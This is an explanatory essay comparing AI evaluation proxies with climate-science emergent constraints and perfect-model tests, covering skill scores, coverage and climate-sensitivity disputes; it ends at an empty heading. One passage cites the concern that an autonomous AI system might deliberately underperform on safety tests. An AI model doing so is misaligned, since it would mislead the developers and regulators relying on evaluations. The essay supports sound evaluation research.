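# Validating evaluation proxies for future AI behaviour against known ground truth

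## Predicting what a future system will do, and checking the prediction

An evaluation proxy is a quantity that someone measures now to predict another that nobody can observe yet. AI developers depend on proxies each time they release a system. Before releasing a language model, for example, a developer might ask it a few thousand times for help with a cyberattack and infer from the answers how it will behave among millions of users. A regulator with the power to block the release has to make the same inference. Climate scientists have a similar problem on a longer timescale, since governments want to know how much the climate will warm over the coming century and instruments only record it up to today.

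Researchers can test whether a proxy is trustworthy by trying it on cases with known answers. Climate science has the most developed methods for this. A climate model simulates both the present and the future on a computer, so researchers can check a proxy's prediction against the simulated future. The corresponding tests for language models are newer.

### Evaluations as forecasts

*Forecast verification*, the guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, compares a forecast to an experiment, which is not considered complete until its result is known. Many AI evaluations are incomplete by that standard. For example, "The language model passed our safety tests" implies something about how the model will behave in use, but it includes no number that later events could contradict.

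In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alan Chan notes that users make a far wider range of requests to a language model than any evaluator can, so it is often unclear how much test results show about real use. He proposes a "prediction evaluation". Suppose a developer submits a language model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator creates more tests in the same task category and describes them to the developer, who works in a monitored environment and cannot run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each new test, and the regulator compares these predictions with the model's results. A developer who does little better than chance, about half right on yes-or-no questions, probably has a poor understanding of how its own test results generalise. Chan lists possible responses, from requesting more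 testing to blocking deployment.

Fifty per cent accuracy is a low bar, though. If the language model succeeds on nine tests in ten, anyone who always predicts success will be right 90 per cent of the time. Chan gives a better standard in his appendix. The developer should at least predict more accurately than a control group of people who know only basic facts about the language model, such as its size and the amount of computation used to train it.

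Chan himself is unsure that the exercise is worth the trouble. A developer in doubt could run a wider range of tests and skip the predictions. It may also turn out that hardly anyone predicts such results well, in which case a regulator would learn little from grading individual developers. More tests help, but they don't show how well the results hold outside the tests, which is what the regulator needs to know. A more serious limit is that the predictions are checked against other tests, so good predictions are only indirect evidence about real use.

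*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) expands the idea into a research programme and argues that predictability should take priority over performance. It gives the example of six self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can tell in advance when not to use the car. Two others fail in no pattern that a simple predictor can find. A passenger would much prefer to own one of the first two. But a system that fails every time is also perfectly predictable, so the paper asks for a balance between predictability and performance.

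### The terms of a test

Suppose a developer has released ten language models and is about to release an eleventh. In testing, 2 per cent of the new model's answers contain dangerous advice. That rate is the *proxy*. The *target* is the rate among real users over the following six months, and the *ground truth* is the value the developer eventually measures for it, say 3 per cent. The developer looks at eight of the older models, the *calibration set*, and finds that the rate in use was about 1.25 times the rate in testing, which gives a forecast of 2.5 per cent for the new model. The other two older models are the *held-out set*, which the developer did not use to estimate that factor. If the factor gives a forecast of 4 per cent for one of them and the true rate was 12 per cent, the developer should not apply it to the eleventh model.

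An error of half a percentage point sounds small, but one cannot judge it without knowing how well a lazier forecast would have done. The *persistence baseline* is the forecast that nothing will change from the last known value. If the tenth language model gave dangerous advice in 5 per cent of its answers in use, persistence forecasts 5 per cent for the eleventh and misses by 2 points. *Skill* is the reduction in error relative to such a baseline:

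$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the predictor}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

The skill here is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect predictor has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

Skill is lower on real weather data. *Forecast verification* lists ten days of temperature forecasts with an average error of 2.8 °C. Persistence, which copies the previous day's temperature, can be scored on only nine of those days. Over those nine days, the forecast errors totalled 22 °C and the persistence errors would have totalled 41 °C, so the skill is 1 − 22/41, or 0.46.

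A skill score means little unless its baseline is named, because the choice of baseline can change how skilful the forecasts appear. The same guide gives an invented year of rain forecasts that are right on 304 days out of 365, or 83 per cent. The guide's own calculation puts their skill at 0.61 relative to random chance. But forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 days, and relative to that baseline the skill is 1 − 61/105, or 0.42.

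Predictive skill can also be near zero even after much work. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers tried to predict six outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. Freiesleben and Zezulka report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026) that the best of 160 entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-off, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average. The organisers could learn this only because they had the actual outcomes to score the entries against.

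*Coverage* is the share of true outcomes that fall inside the stated prediction intervals. If a forecaster gives twenty 90 per cent intervals, about eighteen should contain the true outcome. If only fourteen do, coverage is 70 per cent and the forecaster is overconfident. Wide intervals make good coverage easy (an interval from 0 to 100 per cent always contains the outcome), so a test should also report skill.

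Even the best possible predictor will make some error. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an event that happens with probability 0.7. The best possible forecaster predicts 0.7 every time and has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always predicts 0.5. Its skill relative to that baseline is only 0.16, even though no forecaster could do better. Because language models usually answer with some randomness, a rate over many answers is a better target for prediction than any single answer.

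Held-out sets come from machine learning, where researchers use them in nearly every *benchmark*, a standard set of problems with a fixed way of scoring. The held-out items in a benchmark are individual examples, such as photographs to classify. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions under which a score on these examples carries over to new ones: the examples had no influence on the system, they are independent draws from the same population, and there are enough of them. Even a small departure from these conditions can noticeably change scores. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, by imitating the original way of collecting pictures, existing systems did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new version, though their ranking stayed the same. Testing a proxy for future behaviour requires holding out whole systems. These are few, many are related to each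 other, and next year's language model is certainly not a random draw from the same population as last year's.

### Two prediction tasks

Calling an evaluation predictive can mean two things. A developer may measure the proxy on a new language model and predict what that model will do in other circumstances, or measure proxies on today's language models and predict the behaviour of one that does not exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, distinguish the two and list the assumptions each requires.

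To test an existing system, evaluators design a proxy for the dangerous task, and if the language model fails the proxy, they conclude that it can't do the dangerous task either. That follows only if anything that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy, and if the evaluators have elicited the model's full capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think both assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people, provided that the evaluators know the field as well as the attackers do and have better access to the system. They see no clear way to defend the assumptions for AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use a method no human would think of or deliberately underperform on the test.

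To predict whether a future system will be dangerous, developers look for precursors, which are abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor, and if the precursor appears early enough for someone to detect it before further training produces the dangerous ability. The forecasts must also be accurate. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that a track record could give some confidence in the forecasts, but that none existed and there might be too few generations of AI left to build one before the systems become dangerous.

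Some properties of a future AI system are harder to predict than others. Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text. The computation used in this stage, called *pretraining compute*, is a rough measure of scale. *Post-training* then adjusts the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding helpful answers and the refusal of harmful requests. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that forecasts the accuracy of its next language model from compute, the amount of text and the size of the network before paying for the training. Accuracy measures *capability*, which is what a system can do. *Propensity* is what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. For example, a language model that writes a working exploit in 40 of 100 attempts on request may write none unasked. Because post-training can change a propensity without any change in scale,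 there is less reason to expect propensity to follow a smooth curve with scale than there is for capability.

Good results on a current system are therefore no evidence about its successors. A test suite might predict the current language model's behaviour in use to within half a percentage point but be useless for the next model, which was post-trained differently.

### Four ways of knowing the truth

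A test of either kind of prediction needs cases with a known answer, and researchers get them in four ways.

| Source of the truth | Example | What the test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | A perfect-model test, in which one climate simulation plays the real world | Whether the method recovers a future that the researcher knows completely, over many repetitions | Whether reality resembles the simulations; an error common to all of them stays hidden |
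| Withheld | Leaving one developer's language models out of the fitting | Whether the relation between proxy and target holds for systems outside the calibration set | Whether it still holds for systems beyond the range of all existing ones |
| Observed later | A forecast before release and a count afterwards, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation | Whether the forecast was right under real conditions | Anything in time for the decision it was about; behaviour too rare or too well hidden for anyone to count |
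| Planted | Training a known bad behaviour into a language model and then running the evaluation on it | Whether the evaluation finds a behaviour that is certainly there | Whether behaviour that arises unplanned looks like the planted kind |

Simulation and planting give the most certain ground truth but the most artificial cases. Observation after release gives the most realistic cases, but its ground truth is the least certain and contains errors. *Forecast verification* notes that meteorologists mostly ignore errors in their observations, which works as long as those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecast. That condition will often not hold for language models. Suppose a developer counts dangerous answers with an automatic classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the real rate of dangerous answers is 0.5 per cent, most of the answers the classifier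 flags will be harmless.

### Climate models and climate sensitivity

Research groups build their own climate models, and the models' projections of the future differ. A collection of simulations that address the same question is called an *ensemble*. Since 1995, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has organised ensembles in which the groups run their models under common instructions. CMIP5 and CMIP6 are two successive ensembles.

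A major reason climate models' projections differ is that the models differ in *equilibrium climate sensitivity* (IPCC, 2007). The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines this in the glossary to its Sixth Assessment Report as the change in surface temperature after a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level, once the climate has settled into a steady state. Its best estimate in that report is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

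Nobody can measure this number directly, because the real climate has not settled after a doubling. But researchers can calculate it for a climate model by running simulations, and they can also compare the model's present-day clouds, seasons and rainfall with the real ones. An ensemble of models therefore supplies a few dozen pairs of present and future climates. If the two are correlated across the ensemble, a measurement of the real present may narrow the range for the real future. Climate scientists call such a relation, combined with a real observation, an emergent constraint.

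## How an emergent constraint turns a present observation into a climate projection

Researchers who look for an emergent constraint start from one future change in the climate and search for a present-day feature that predicts it. Climate modellers more routinely compare their simulations with the present climate, assuming that a model with realistic temperatures and rainfall today will also produce a realistic future. In *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change*, Hall, Cox and colleagues (2019) point out that it is unclear how much these features have to do with the response to greenhouse gases. A model could simulate today's climate poorly and still warm by the right amount.

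### The method, with an example

The method has four steps:

1. In every climate model of an ensemble, compute an observable x from the simulated present and a change y from the simulated future.
2. Fit a straight line across the ensemble, y = a + bx + e, where e is the amount by which a climate model misses the line.
3. Insert the value of x that instruments have measured in the real world.
4. Work out how uncertain the resulting y is.

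Here x is the proxy, y is the target and the climate models are the calibration set.

Suppose y is warming in °C and the fit gives a = 1.0 and b = 0.8. The residual standard deviation, the typical size of e, is 0.4. Instruments measure x as 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the projection is 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.0 °C.

Its uncertainty has two sources. Climate models scatter around the line, so even a perfect measurement of x would leave a standard deviation of 0.4. The measurement error also carries over into y, multiplied by the slope, which adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

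$$\sigma_y = \sqrt{0.4^2 + (0.8 \times 0.5)^2} \approx 0.57$$

Without the observation, the uncertainty in y would be its spread across the ensemble. If x varies across the climate models with a standard deviation of 1, that spread is √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.89, so the observation has cut the uncertainty by a little more than a third. Better instruments could cut it further, but never below 0.4. An observation with a standard deviation of 1 would not reduce the uncertainty, because it would constrain x no more tightly than the ensemble does. Hall and colleagues therefore want the measurement uncertainty to be small compared with the range of simulated values. They also warn against reading y off the line at the most likely value of x, because that ignores both sources of error.

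The figure of 0.57 is itself too small, because it treats a and b as known. Researchers estimate them from a few dozen climate models at most, and the uncertainty in the fitted line widens the result. The usual regression formula replaces the residual standard deviation s with

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{N\sigma^2}}$$

where N is the number of climate models, and x̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x among them. With 16 climate models and an observation in the middle of the ensemble, the standard deviation of the projection rises only to about 0.58. If the observation lies two ensemble standard deviations from the middle, it rises to about 0.61. An observation outside the range of all the climate models is riskier than the formula suggests, since nobody has checked that the line stays straight out there.

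A larger assumption is that the Earth follows the same relation as the climate models and lies no further from the fitted line than they typically do. The fit can't test this, because the Earth's y is unknown. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How Are Emergent Constraints Quantifying Uncertainty and What Do They Leave Behind?*, find the statistical assumptions behind the existing methods strong and hard to defend, and conclude that researchers who rely on these assumptions underreport their uncertainty.

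### Snow in spring and snow in a warmer century

Some physical cases make the assumption easier to believe. The best known is snow albedo feedback. Albedo is the fraction of sunlight a surface reflects, and it is much higher for snow than for bare ground. When warming melts snow, the land absorbs more sunlight and warms further. *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback in future climate change* (Hall and Qu, 2006) compared this feedback in 17 climate models and found that its strength varied by a factor of three.

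The strength of the feedback depends on how much the surface albedo falls for each degree of warming, and on how much of that change remains at the top of the atmosphere after air and clouds have weakened it. The climate models hardly differed on the second factor. In most of them, a change in surface albedo changed the albedo of the whole planet by half as much, to within 10 per cent. Nearly all of the spread came from the first factor, so Hall and Qu used that as their y. They computed it from the change in April albedo and April temperature between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries, over land north of 30°N.

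Snow also retreats every spring. Hall and Qu calculated x from simulations of the twentieth century by dividing the change in albedo from April to May by the change in temperature over the same period. Across the 17 climate models, x explained 92 per cent of the variance in y. The slope was close to one, so a climate model's albedo change per degree was nearly the same in spring as over two centuries.

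Hall and Qu's explanation is that snow responds quickly to warmth. By May it has already adjusted to May temperatures, so it makes little difference whether the warmth comes from the season or from greenhouse gases. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, a review of the field, give a simple theory of when such a substitution works. Take a quantity that needs a time τ to adjust to a change in its surroundings, and let the surroundings rise and fall ω/2π times a year. Then

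$$\text{long-term response} = \text{seasonal response} \times \sqrt{1 + \omega^2\tau^2}$$

with both responses measured per degree. If snow takes a week to adjust, the factor for a yearly cycle is about 1.007, and the seasonal response can stand in for the long-term one. For a quantity that takes ten years to adjust, the factor is about 63. The carbon in a forest is a slow quantity of this kind. Its seasonal swings would grossly understate its eventual change, and a researcher would need to know τ for each climate model before the swings were of any use.

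The seasonal cycle is also more practical to measure because it repeats every year. Nearly two decades of satellite data were enough for a stable average, whereas a direct test of the long-term feedback would need a century of albedo measurements. When Hall and Qu compared the climate models with the satellite estimate, three models were very close to the observed range, eleven had a feedback that was too weak, and three had one that was too strong.

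This comparison is less certain than the correlation. The satellites measured reflected light in a single visible channel, so the researchers who compiled the record had to infer the albedo at other wavelengths. Hall and Qu could not quantify the resulting error. They argued that it was unlikely to explain the gap between the satellite record and the weakest climate models, since the record would have to overstate the fall in albedo from April to May by a factor of two. They proposed that observers measure the seasonal change more accurately and that modellers correct how their models simulate snow, after which the projections would converge. They did not publish a new projection with a probability attached.

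### Climate sensitivity from fluctuations in temperature

Unlike snow albedo feedback, which is a single process, equilibrium climate sensitivity is the combined result of many, including the response of clouds. Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018) tried to constrain climate sensitivity directly in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*.

Warming since the nineteenth century is a poor guide to climate sensitivity. Cox and colleagues show that climate models with high and low sensitivity reproduce the historical record about equally well. More sensitive models respond more slowly, and models also differ in how much heat their oceans take up and in their forcing, which is the imbalance that greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences create between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it emits. These differences can offset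 the differences in sensitivity. Cox and colleagues therefore removed the warming trend and studied the fluctuations around it.

They justified this with a model of the climate that fits on one line, which the physicist Klaus Hasselmann published in 1976:

$$C\,\frac{d\Delta T}{dt} = Q - \lambda\,\Delta T$$

ΔT is the departure of global temperature from its average, C is the heat capacity of the system, and Q is the forcing. The feedback factor λ measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat as it warms. If λ is small, a random disturbance changes the temperature more, and the change takes longer to fade. A small λ also means more eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. This warming, called the sensitivity, equals Q₂ₓ/λ, where Q₂ₓ is the forcing from the doubling. Larger and longer-lasting temperature fluctuations should therefore go with higher sensitivity.

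If Q is random noise from year to year with standard deviation σ_Q, the equation has a known solution. The correlation between one year's temperature and the next is α = exp(−λ/C), and the variance of temperature is σ_T² = σ_Q²/(2λC). The heat capacity is unknown, but combining the two expressions eliminates it:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{Q_{2x}}{\sigma_Q}\,\Psi, \qquad \Psi = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{-\ln \alpha}}$$

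Ψ can be calculated from a temperature record alone. Nobody can observe Q₂ₓ in the real world, and the satellite records are too short for a reliable σ_Q. But across the climate models, the ratio Q₂ₓ/σ_Q was only weakly correlated with sensitivity, so Cox and colleagues used its average, 8.7. Their theory then predicts a line with slope 8.7 × √2, or about 12.2 using unrounded figures.

They took 16 CMIP5 climate models, one from each research centre, and calculated Ψ from 1880 to 2016 in moving 55-year windows, removing a linear trend from each window. The fitted slope was 12.1. Inserting the observed Ψ and including the uncertainty of the fitted line gave a best estimate of climate sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 66 per cent range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. This range was about 60 per cent narrower than the IPCC's likely range at the time, 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The estimated probability of a sensitivity above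 4.5 °C was less than 1 per cent.

The close match between 12.1 and 12.2 is impressive, though somewhat less so given how the window was chosen. Cox and colleagues tried a range of window widths and settled on 55 years, where the uncertainty in the result was smallest and the two slopes agreed best. The best estimate changed little with the window width, but the narrow range around it depended on that choice.

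### The dispute over the result

Within weeks, RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, objected that natural variations usually provide information about the transient sensitivity (the warming while the climate is still adjusting), and that it was not entirely clear how they could give a good estimate of the equilibrium value. The theory also treats the climate as a single box with a single heat capacity, although the deep ocean takes centuries to warm.

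In *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints*, Williamson, Cox and Nijsse (2018) addressed this objection by solving two more realistic models, one with a second box for the deep ocean and one in which heat diffuses continuously downwards. Ψ is not exactly proportional to sensitivity in either model. But in the two-box model, with values typical of CMIP5, the upper box adjusts in about 4 years and the deep ocean in about 250, so the upper box dominates the yearly fluctuations and the proportionality nearly holds. It also nearly holds in the diffusion model. This answers the objection well for climates that resemble the CMIP5 models, which is all that Williamson and colleagues claim.

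The more damaging criticism is that the theory requires the forcing to be random noise, whereas the historical record contains volcanic eruptions, aerosols and a nonlinear rise in greenhouse gases. Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018), in *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, repeated the analysis on control runs, simulations in which nothing outside the climate system changes. Ψ and sensitivity were still correlated, but the fitted line was different. With the new line, the observed Ψ gave a sensitivity of 4.0 °C, and the 95 per cent range was 2.6 to 5.4 °C instead of the original 1.6 to 4.0 °C.

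They found other weaknesses. When they cut the control runs into stretches of 137 years, the length of the historical record, only about 7 per cent of their samples gave a correlation as strong as the original 0.77. Using only the temperature record before 1963 raised the estimate to 3.3 °C. Adding six more climate models lowered the share of variance that Ψ explained from 59 to 42 per cent.

*Cox et al. reply* (2018), which Williamson, Cox and Nijsse summarise, answers the point about forcing. If the forcing is the same in all the climate models, the relation between Ψ and sensitivity should become tighter, though its slope changes. Stronger forcing should make the slope shallower, and Cox and his co-authors found this in the historical runs. After they divided Ψ by the estimated forcing in each climate model, the slopes for the control and historical runs were very similar.

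This explains why the two lines differ, and means that 4.0 °C is no better an estimate than 2.8 °C. Po-Chedley and colleagues applied an observation that includes the effects of eruptions and greenhouse gases to a line from simulations that have neither. The historical runs are a fairer match for the historical record, but a constraint based on them works only if the simulated forcing resembles the real forcing. Uncertainty about aerosol forcing was one reason Cox and colleagues gave for avoiding the warming trend.

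The evidence on the choice of climate models is mixed. The original paper had already reported that using all 39 available runs gave a slightly weaker relation and a very similar range. A drop from 59 to 42 per cent still leaves a real correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with a 1 per cent chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C. *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as the original paper, addresses why the constraint works in CMIP5 and not in CMIP6.

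### What a mechanism adds to a correlation

A correlation across climate models may not hold for the Earth, and with so few models it may even be a coincidence. A physical mechanism gives a reason to expect the same relation in the real climate. For example, warm air melts snow both in the models and on Earth.

An explanation also makes the relation easier to refute. Hall and Qu's explanation implies a slope near one, and the Hasselmann equation implies a particular slope for Ψ, so the data could have contradicted either. A correlation that someone finds by searching through climate model output comes with no predicted slope to test.

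A further test is to change x and see whether y changes too. Suppose modellers correct the albedo of deep snow, which Hall and Qu's preliminary results linked to the spread in the feedback. If the mechanism is right, the climate models should converge on both the spring retreat of snow and the long-term feedback. If the correlation was a coincidence, the long-term feedback will vary across models as much as before. Hall and colleagues note that a successful constraint could eventually disappear, because once the models converge there is no spread left to fit a line to.

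A mechanism also indicates where the relation might stop holding, which the correlation alone would not reveal. The theory that links fluctuations to sensitivity assumes small changes around a stable state. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues warn that it may fail if the climate passes a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small additional change causes a large shift, such as the dieback of the Amazon rainforest.

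### From proposed to confirmed

Hall and colleagues call a constraint "proposed" if it has a strong correlation but no strong physical explanation. Their example is a correlation between climate sensitivity and errors in the simulated tropical rain belt, with no obvious process connecting the two. A constraint is "confirmed" when researchers have documented that a mechanism in the climate models produces the correlation. In practice confirmation comes in degrees, and they doubt that any constraint will ever be completely confirmed, but they give three indicators of progress.

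The first is a plausible mechanism. In the CMIP5 models, clouds outside the tropics brighten in warm weather, and the models in which this effect is strong also show strong brightening under climate change. A likely reason is that warmth turns ice particles in clouds into liquid droplets, which are usually smaller and fall as rain less readily. This should happen whatever causes the warmth. When researchers first proposed the constraint, nobody had shown that this process was operating in the models.

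Later research on these clouds showed that it is, which counts as verification of the mechanism. Researchers can verify a mechanism by tracing through a climate model's output how a difference in x leads to a difference in y, or by deriving the relation from simplified equations. This is easiest when x and y involve the same single process on different timescales, as with snow. Climate sensitivity is much harder because many feedbacks contribute to it. When two constraints on sensitivity contradict each other, Hall and colleagues consider neither confirmed and advise researchers to constrain the separate feedbacks instead.

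Researchers can test an emergent constraint out of sample, without understanding its mechanism, by checking whether the relation reappears in an ensemble other than the one in which they found it. The test is never fully independent, because new climate models are developed from old ones. Even so, Hall and colleagues say that a constraint that fails it cannot be confirmed and therefore "cannot offer a constraint on future climate change".

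The snow albedo constraint does well on all three indicators. The temperature variability constraint has a plausible mechanism and some theoretical support, but its failure in CMIP6 counts heavily against it under these criteria, which Cox co-authored.

Confirmation can take years, and governments have to plan in the meantime. Hall and colleagues think partly confirmed constraints should not be ignored, provided that each projection comes with a likelihood that reflects how far the constraint has been confirmed. They defend the IPCC's 2013 projection of Arctic sea ice on these grounds. The IPCC knew that several features of present-day ice were correlated across climate models with the year in which the summer ice disappears. The mechanisms behind these correlations were plausible, but nobody had analysed them. The IPCC also knew that most of the models simulated these features inaccurately.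 It selected the most realistic models and judged a nearly ice-free September before mid-century "likely" under high emissions, about two decades earlier than the average of all the CMIP5 models.

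## How a perfect-model test works

A plausible mechanism is a reason to trust an emergent constraint, but it doesn't show how large the constraint's errors are likely to be. Researchers measure those errors with a perfect-model test, in which one climate model stands in for the real world. That model is called perfect because its output is treated as the truth in the test, though it may still have errors.

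### The procedure

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Remove one climate model from the ensemble.
2. Treat its simulated present as if instruments had measured it. These values are the pseudo-observations.
3. Apply the prediction method to the pseudo-observations and the remaining climate models, without looking at the removed model's future.
4. Compare the prediction with the future that the removed model simulated.
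5. Put the model back, remove another, and repeat until every model has played the real world once.

In each round, the remaining climate models are the calibration set, and the removed model is a held-out set of one. Step 3 also rules out choosing the observable x because it correlated well with future warming across the whole ensemble, since the removed model would then have influenced the method.

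Suppose an ensemble has five climate models, P to T, and the method is a straight line that predicts warming from x. Each row below comes from a line fitted to the other four models.

| Climate model | x | Actual warming (°C) | Predicted from x | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 3.75 |
| Q | 2 | 2.4 | 2.73 | 3.65 |
| R | 3 | 3.6 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| S | 4 | 3.9 | 4.29 | 3.28 |
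| T | 5 | 5.1 | 4.70 | 2.98 |

The last column is the prediction of the *unconstrained ensemble*, which is the climate models' projections before they are adjusted using observations. This is the usual baseline in a perfect-model test. Persistence, which assumes no change, would be too easy to beat because every climate model warms when greenhouse gases rise.

### Scoring the predictions

The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square error. If f is the predicted change, o is the actual change and there are N rounds,

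$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2}$$

In the example, the RMSE is 0.35 °C for the line and 1.39 °C for the unconstrained ensemble, so the skill is 1 − 0.35/1.39, or 0.75. Most of the gain comes from the climate models at the two ends. For R, which is in the middle, the observation doesn't change the prediction.

Measuring coverage requires a range as well as a best estimate. Suppose the method gives each prediction a 90 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.37 °C. The interval contains the actual warming for P, Q and R but not for S and T, so coverage is 60 per cent. The intervals look too narrow, but with only five cases, even correct intervals would do this badly about one time in twelve, so measuring coverage reliably takes a much larger ensemble.

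A related measure, the ratio of spread to error, divides the typical standard deviation of the predictions by their RMSE. A ratio below 1 means the method is overconfident, and a ratio above 1 means its ranges are wider than they need to be.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) combines accuracy and spread in one number:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[P_f(x) - P_o(x)\right]^2 dx$$

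P_f(x) is the predicted probability that the change will be no larger than x. P_o(x) is 0 for values below the actual change and 1 for values above it. Lower scores are better, and for a single-number prediction the CRPS is the absolute error. A bell-shaped prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C scores 0.12 if it is centred on the truth and 1.72 if its centre is 2 °C off. A wider prediction with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C scores 0.35 and 1.28 in the same two cases, so the narrower prediction does better overall only if it is usually close to the truth.

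### Five methods for projecting Europe's climate

O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024) ran a large and unusually strict perfect-model test in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*. Research groups had developed several methods for adjusting European climate projections using observations. When an earlier study applied these methods to the same real observations, the best estimates were fairly similar but the uncertainty ranges differed substantially. Nobody could tell which ranges to believe, or whether the adjusted projections were better than the unadjusted ones.

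All five methods in the test start from CMIP5-era climate models. O'Reilly and colleagues used 125 simulations from the next generation, CMIP6, as pseudo-observations. They removed each simulation's identifying information, labelled the simulations with random numbers from 1 to 125, and published only the years 1860 to 2014. Five groups then applied their methods to all 125 records as if these were real observations. The organisers revealed the simulated futures only after every group had submitted its projections.

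The groups had to predict how temperature and precipitation would change from 1995–2014 to 2041–2060 under high emissions. They made separate predictions for summer and winter in Northern Europe, Central Europe and the Mediterranean, which makes 12 targets for each of the 125 simulated worlds.

Taking the pseudo-observations from a newer ensemble makes the test harder than leaving out one model at a time. CMIP6 models represent some cloud processes better and use a slightly different history of greenhouse gases and aerosols, and some of them warm more than any CMIP5 model. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore call it an "imperfect model" test. They point out that substantial overconfidence can't really show up in simple leave-one-out tests, where the removed model comes from the same collection as the others.

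The methods use the observed record in different ways, and their success with temperature was uneven:

| Method | How it uses the record | Summer temperature | Winter temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (REA) | Gives more weight to climate models that match the record and lie close to the ensemble average | No gain in Central Europe | Worse than no constraint in all three regions |
| B (CALL) | Rescales many runs of a single climate model to fit the record | Gains in Northern and Central Europe, worse in the Mediterranean | Gains, largest in the Mediterranean |
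| C (ClimWIP) | Weights climate models by their match on seven measures and their independence from one another | Lower error in the Mediterranean, none gained in Central Europe | Gains, largest in the Mediterranean |
| D (KCC) | Starts from the range of warming across the ensemble and updates it with the observed warming | Gains in all three regions | Gains, largest in the Mediterranean |
| E (ASK) | Rescales the ensemble's average response to greenhouse gases to fit the record | Gains in all three regions | Worse in Northern Europe |

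In summer, methods B, D and E improved most on their own unconstrained projections in Northern and Central Europe, while C, D and E improved most in the Mediterranean. An earlier perfect-model test of method C on global mean temperature found an improvement of 10 to 20 per cent. That test excluded the direct predecessors of the climate model standing in for the real world. O'Reilly and colleagues did not exclude them, and estimate that this raises method C's measured improvement by a few percentage points.

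No method substantially improved the precipitation projections. In summer, most made hardly any difference, and method E did much worse than using no constraint in Central Europe and the Mediterranean. In winter, many of the adjusted projections were less accurate than the unadjusted ones, especially in Northern Europe.

O'Reilly and colleagues suggest two reasons. Summer warming in Europe is already large compared with natural year-to-year variation, so the record up to 2014 contains a clear signal, whereas the signal in precipitation is much weaker. European precipitation also depends heavily on changes in large-scale atmospheric circulation, which none of the methods constrains directly.

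### Where the gains came from, and what happened to coverage

Of the 125 CMIP6 simulations, 38 came from climate models with a climate sensitivity inside the CMIP5 range, and 87 came from models above it. The temperature projections improved much more, in relative terms, for the 87. The unconstrained projections were further off for these simulations to begin with, and the record up to 2014 contained enough evidence of strong warming for the methods to shift their projections upwards. For the other 38, the unconstrained ensemble was already close, so there was less room to improve.

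This makes an average skill score hard to interpret. A very inaccurate ensemble is an easy baseline to beat, and O'Reilly and colleagues found the largest relative improvements where the unconstrained projections were least accurate. The five methods also had different baselines because they started from different sets of climate models. The 125 simulations include repeated runs of the same models, so they amount to fewer than 125 independent tests.

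In summer, both the adjusted and the unadjusted temperature projections were overconfident in nearly every case. The adjustment brought the ratio of spread to error closer to 1 for method B in Northern and Central Europe and for method C in the Mediterranean, but made method A more overconfident in Northern and Central Europe. If a projection is reliable, about 1 per cent of outcomes fall above its 99th percentile and about 1 per cent below its first. For all five methods, outcomes fell outside that range far more often, particularly on the warm side.

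The overconfidence came mainly from the high-sensitivity simulations. A method that only reweights climate models cannot project more warming than the warmest of them, whereas methods B and E can go beyond the original range because they rescale the response. This limit explains only part of the overconfidence, because most of the CMIP6 changes were within the CMIP5 range and the methods often missed them even though they could in principle have projected them.

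O'Reilly and colleagues also pooled the methods, drawing 5,000 outcomes from each into a combined projection of 25,000. Averaged over the three regions, the combination ranked above every individual method for both summer and winter temperature. The methods' predictions were only moderately correlated, with coefficients mostly below 0.7, so each had extracted different information from the record and some of their errors cancelled. Pooling also widened the ranges, which reduced the share of outcomes beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles to about the expected rate in almost all cases.

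Pooling the methods worked partly because the individual methods were too confident. In the Mediterranean, where method B performed poorly in summer, pooling widened the spread so much that the combination became underconfident, although its average error remained low. For winter precipitation in Northern Europe, the combination too did worse than no constraint, because pooling cannot supply relevant information that the individual methods lack.

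### Does a relation fitted to the past survive a warmer future?

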